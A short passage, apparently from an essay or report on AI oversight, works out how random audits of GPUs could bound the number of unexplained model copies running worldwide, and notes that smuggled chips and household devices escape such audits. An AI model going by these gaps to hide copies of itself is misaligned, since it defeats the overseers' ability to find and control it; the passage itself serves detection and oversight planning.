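The most direct test would be to choose GPUs at random and ask their owners to account for the work on them. If auditors find no unexplained copy on 30,000 GPUs, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 10,000 GPUs holds one. Across the 15 to 20 million GPUs in Guan and colleagues' estimate, that would mean at most 1,500 to 2,000 copies using one GPU each. The limit would double if auditors could recognise only half the copies they saw. It would not cover smuggled chips and household devices, for which good records are scarcest.
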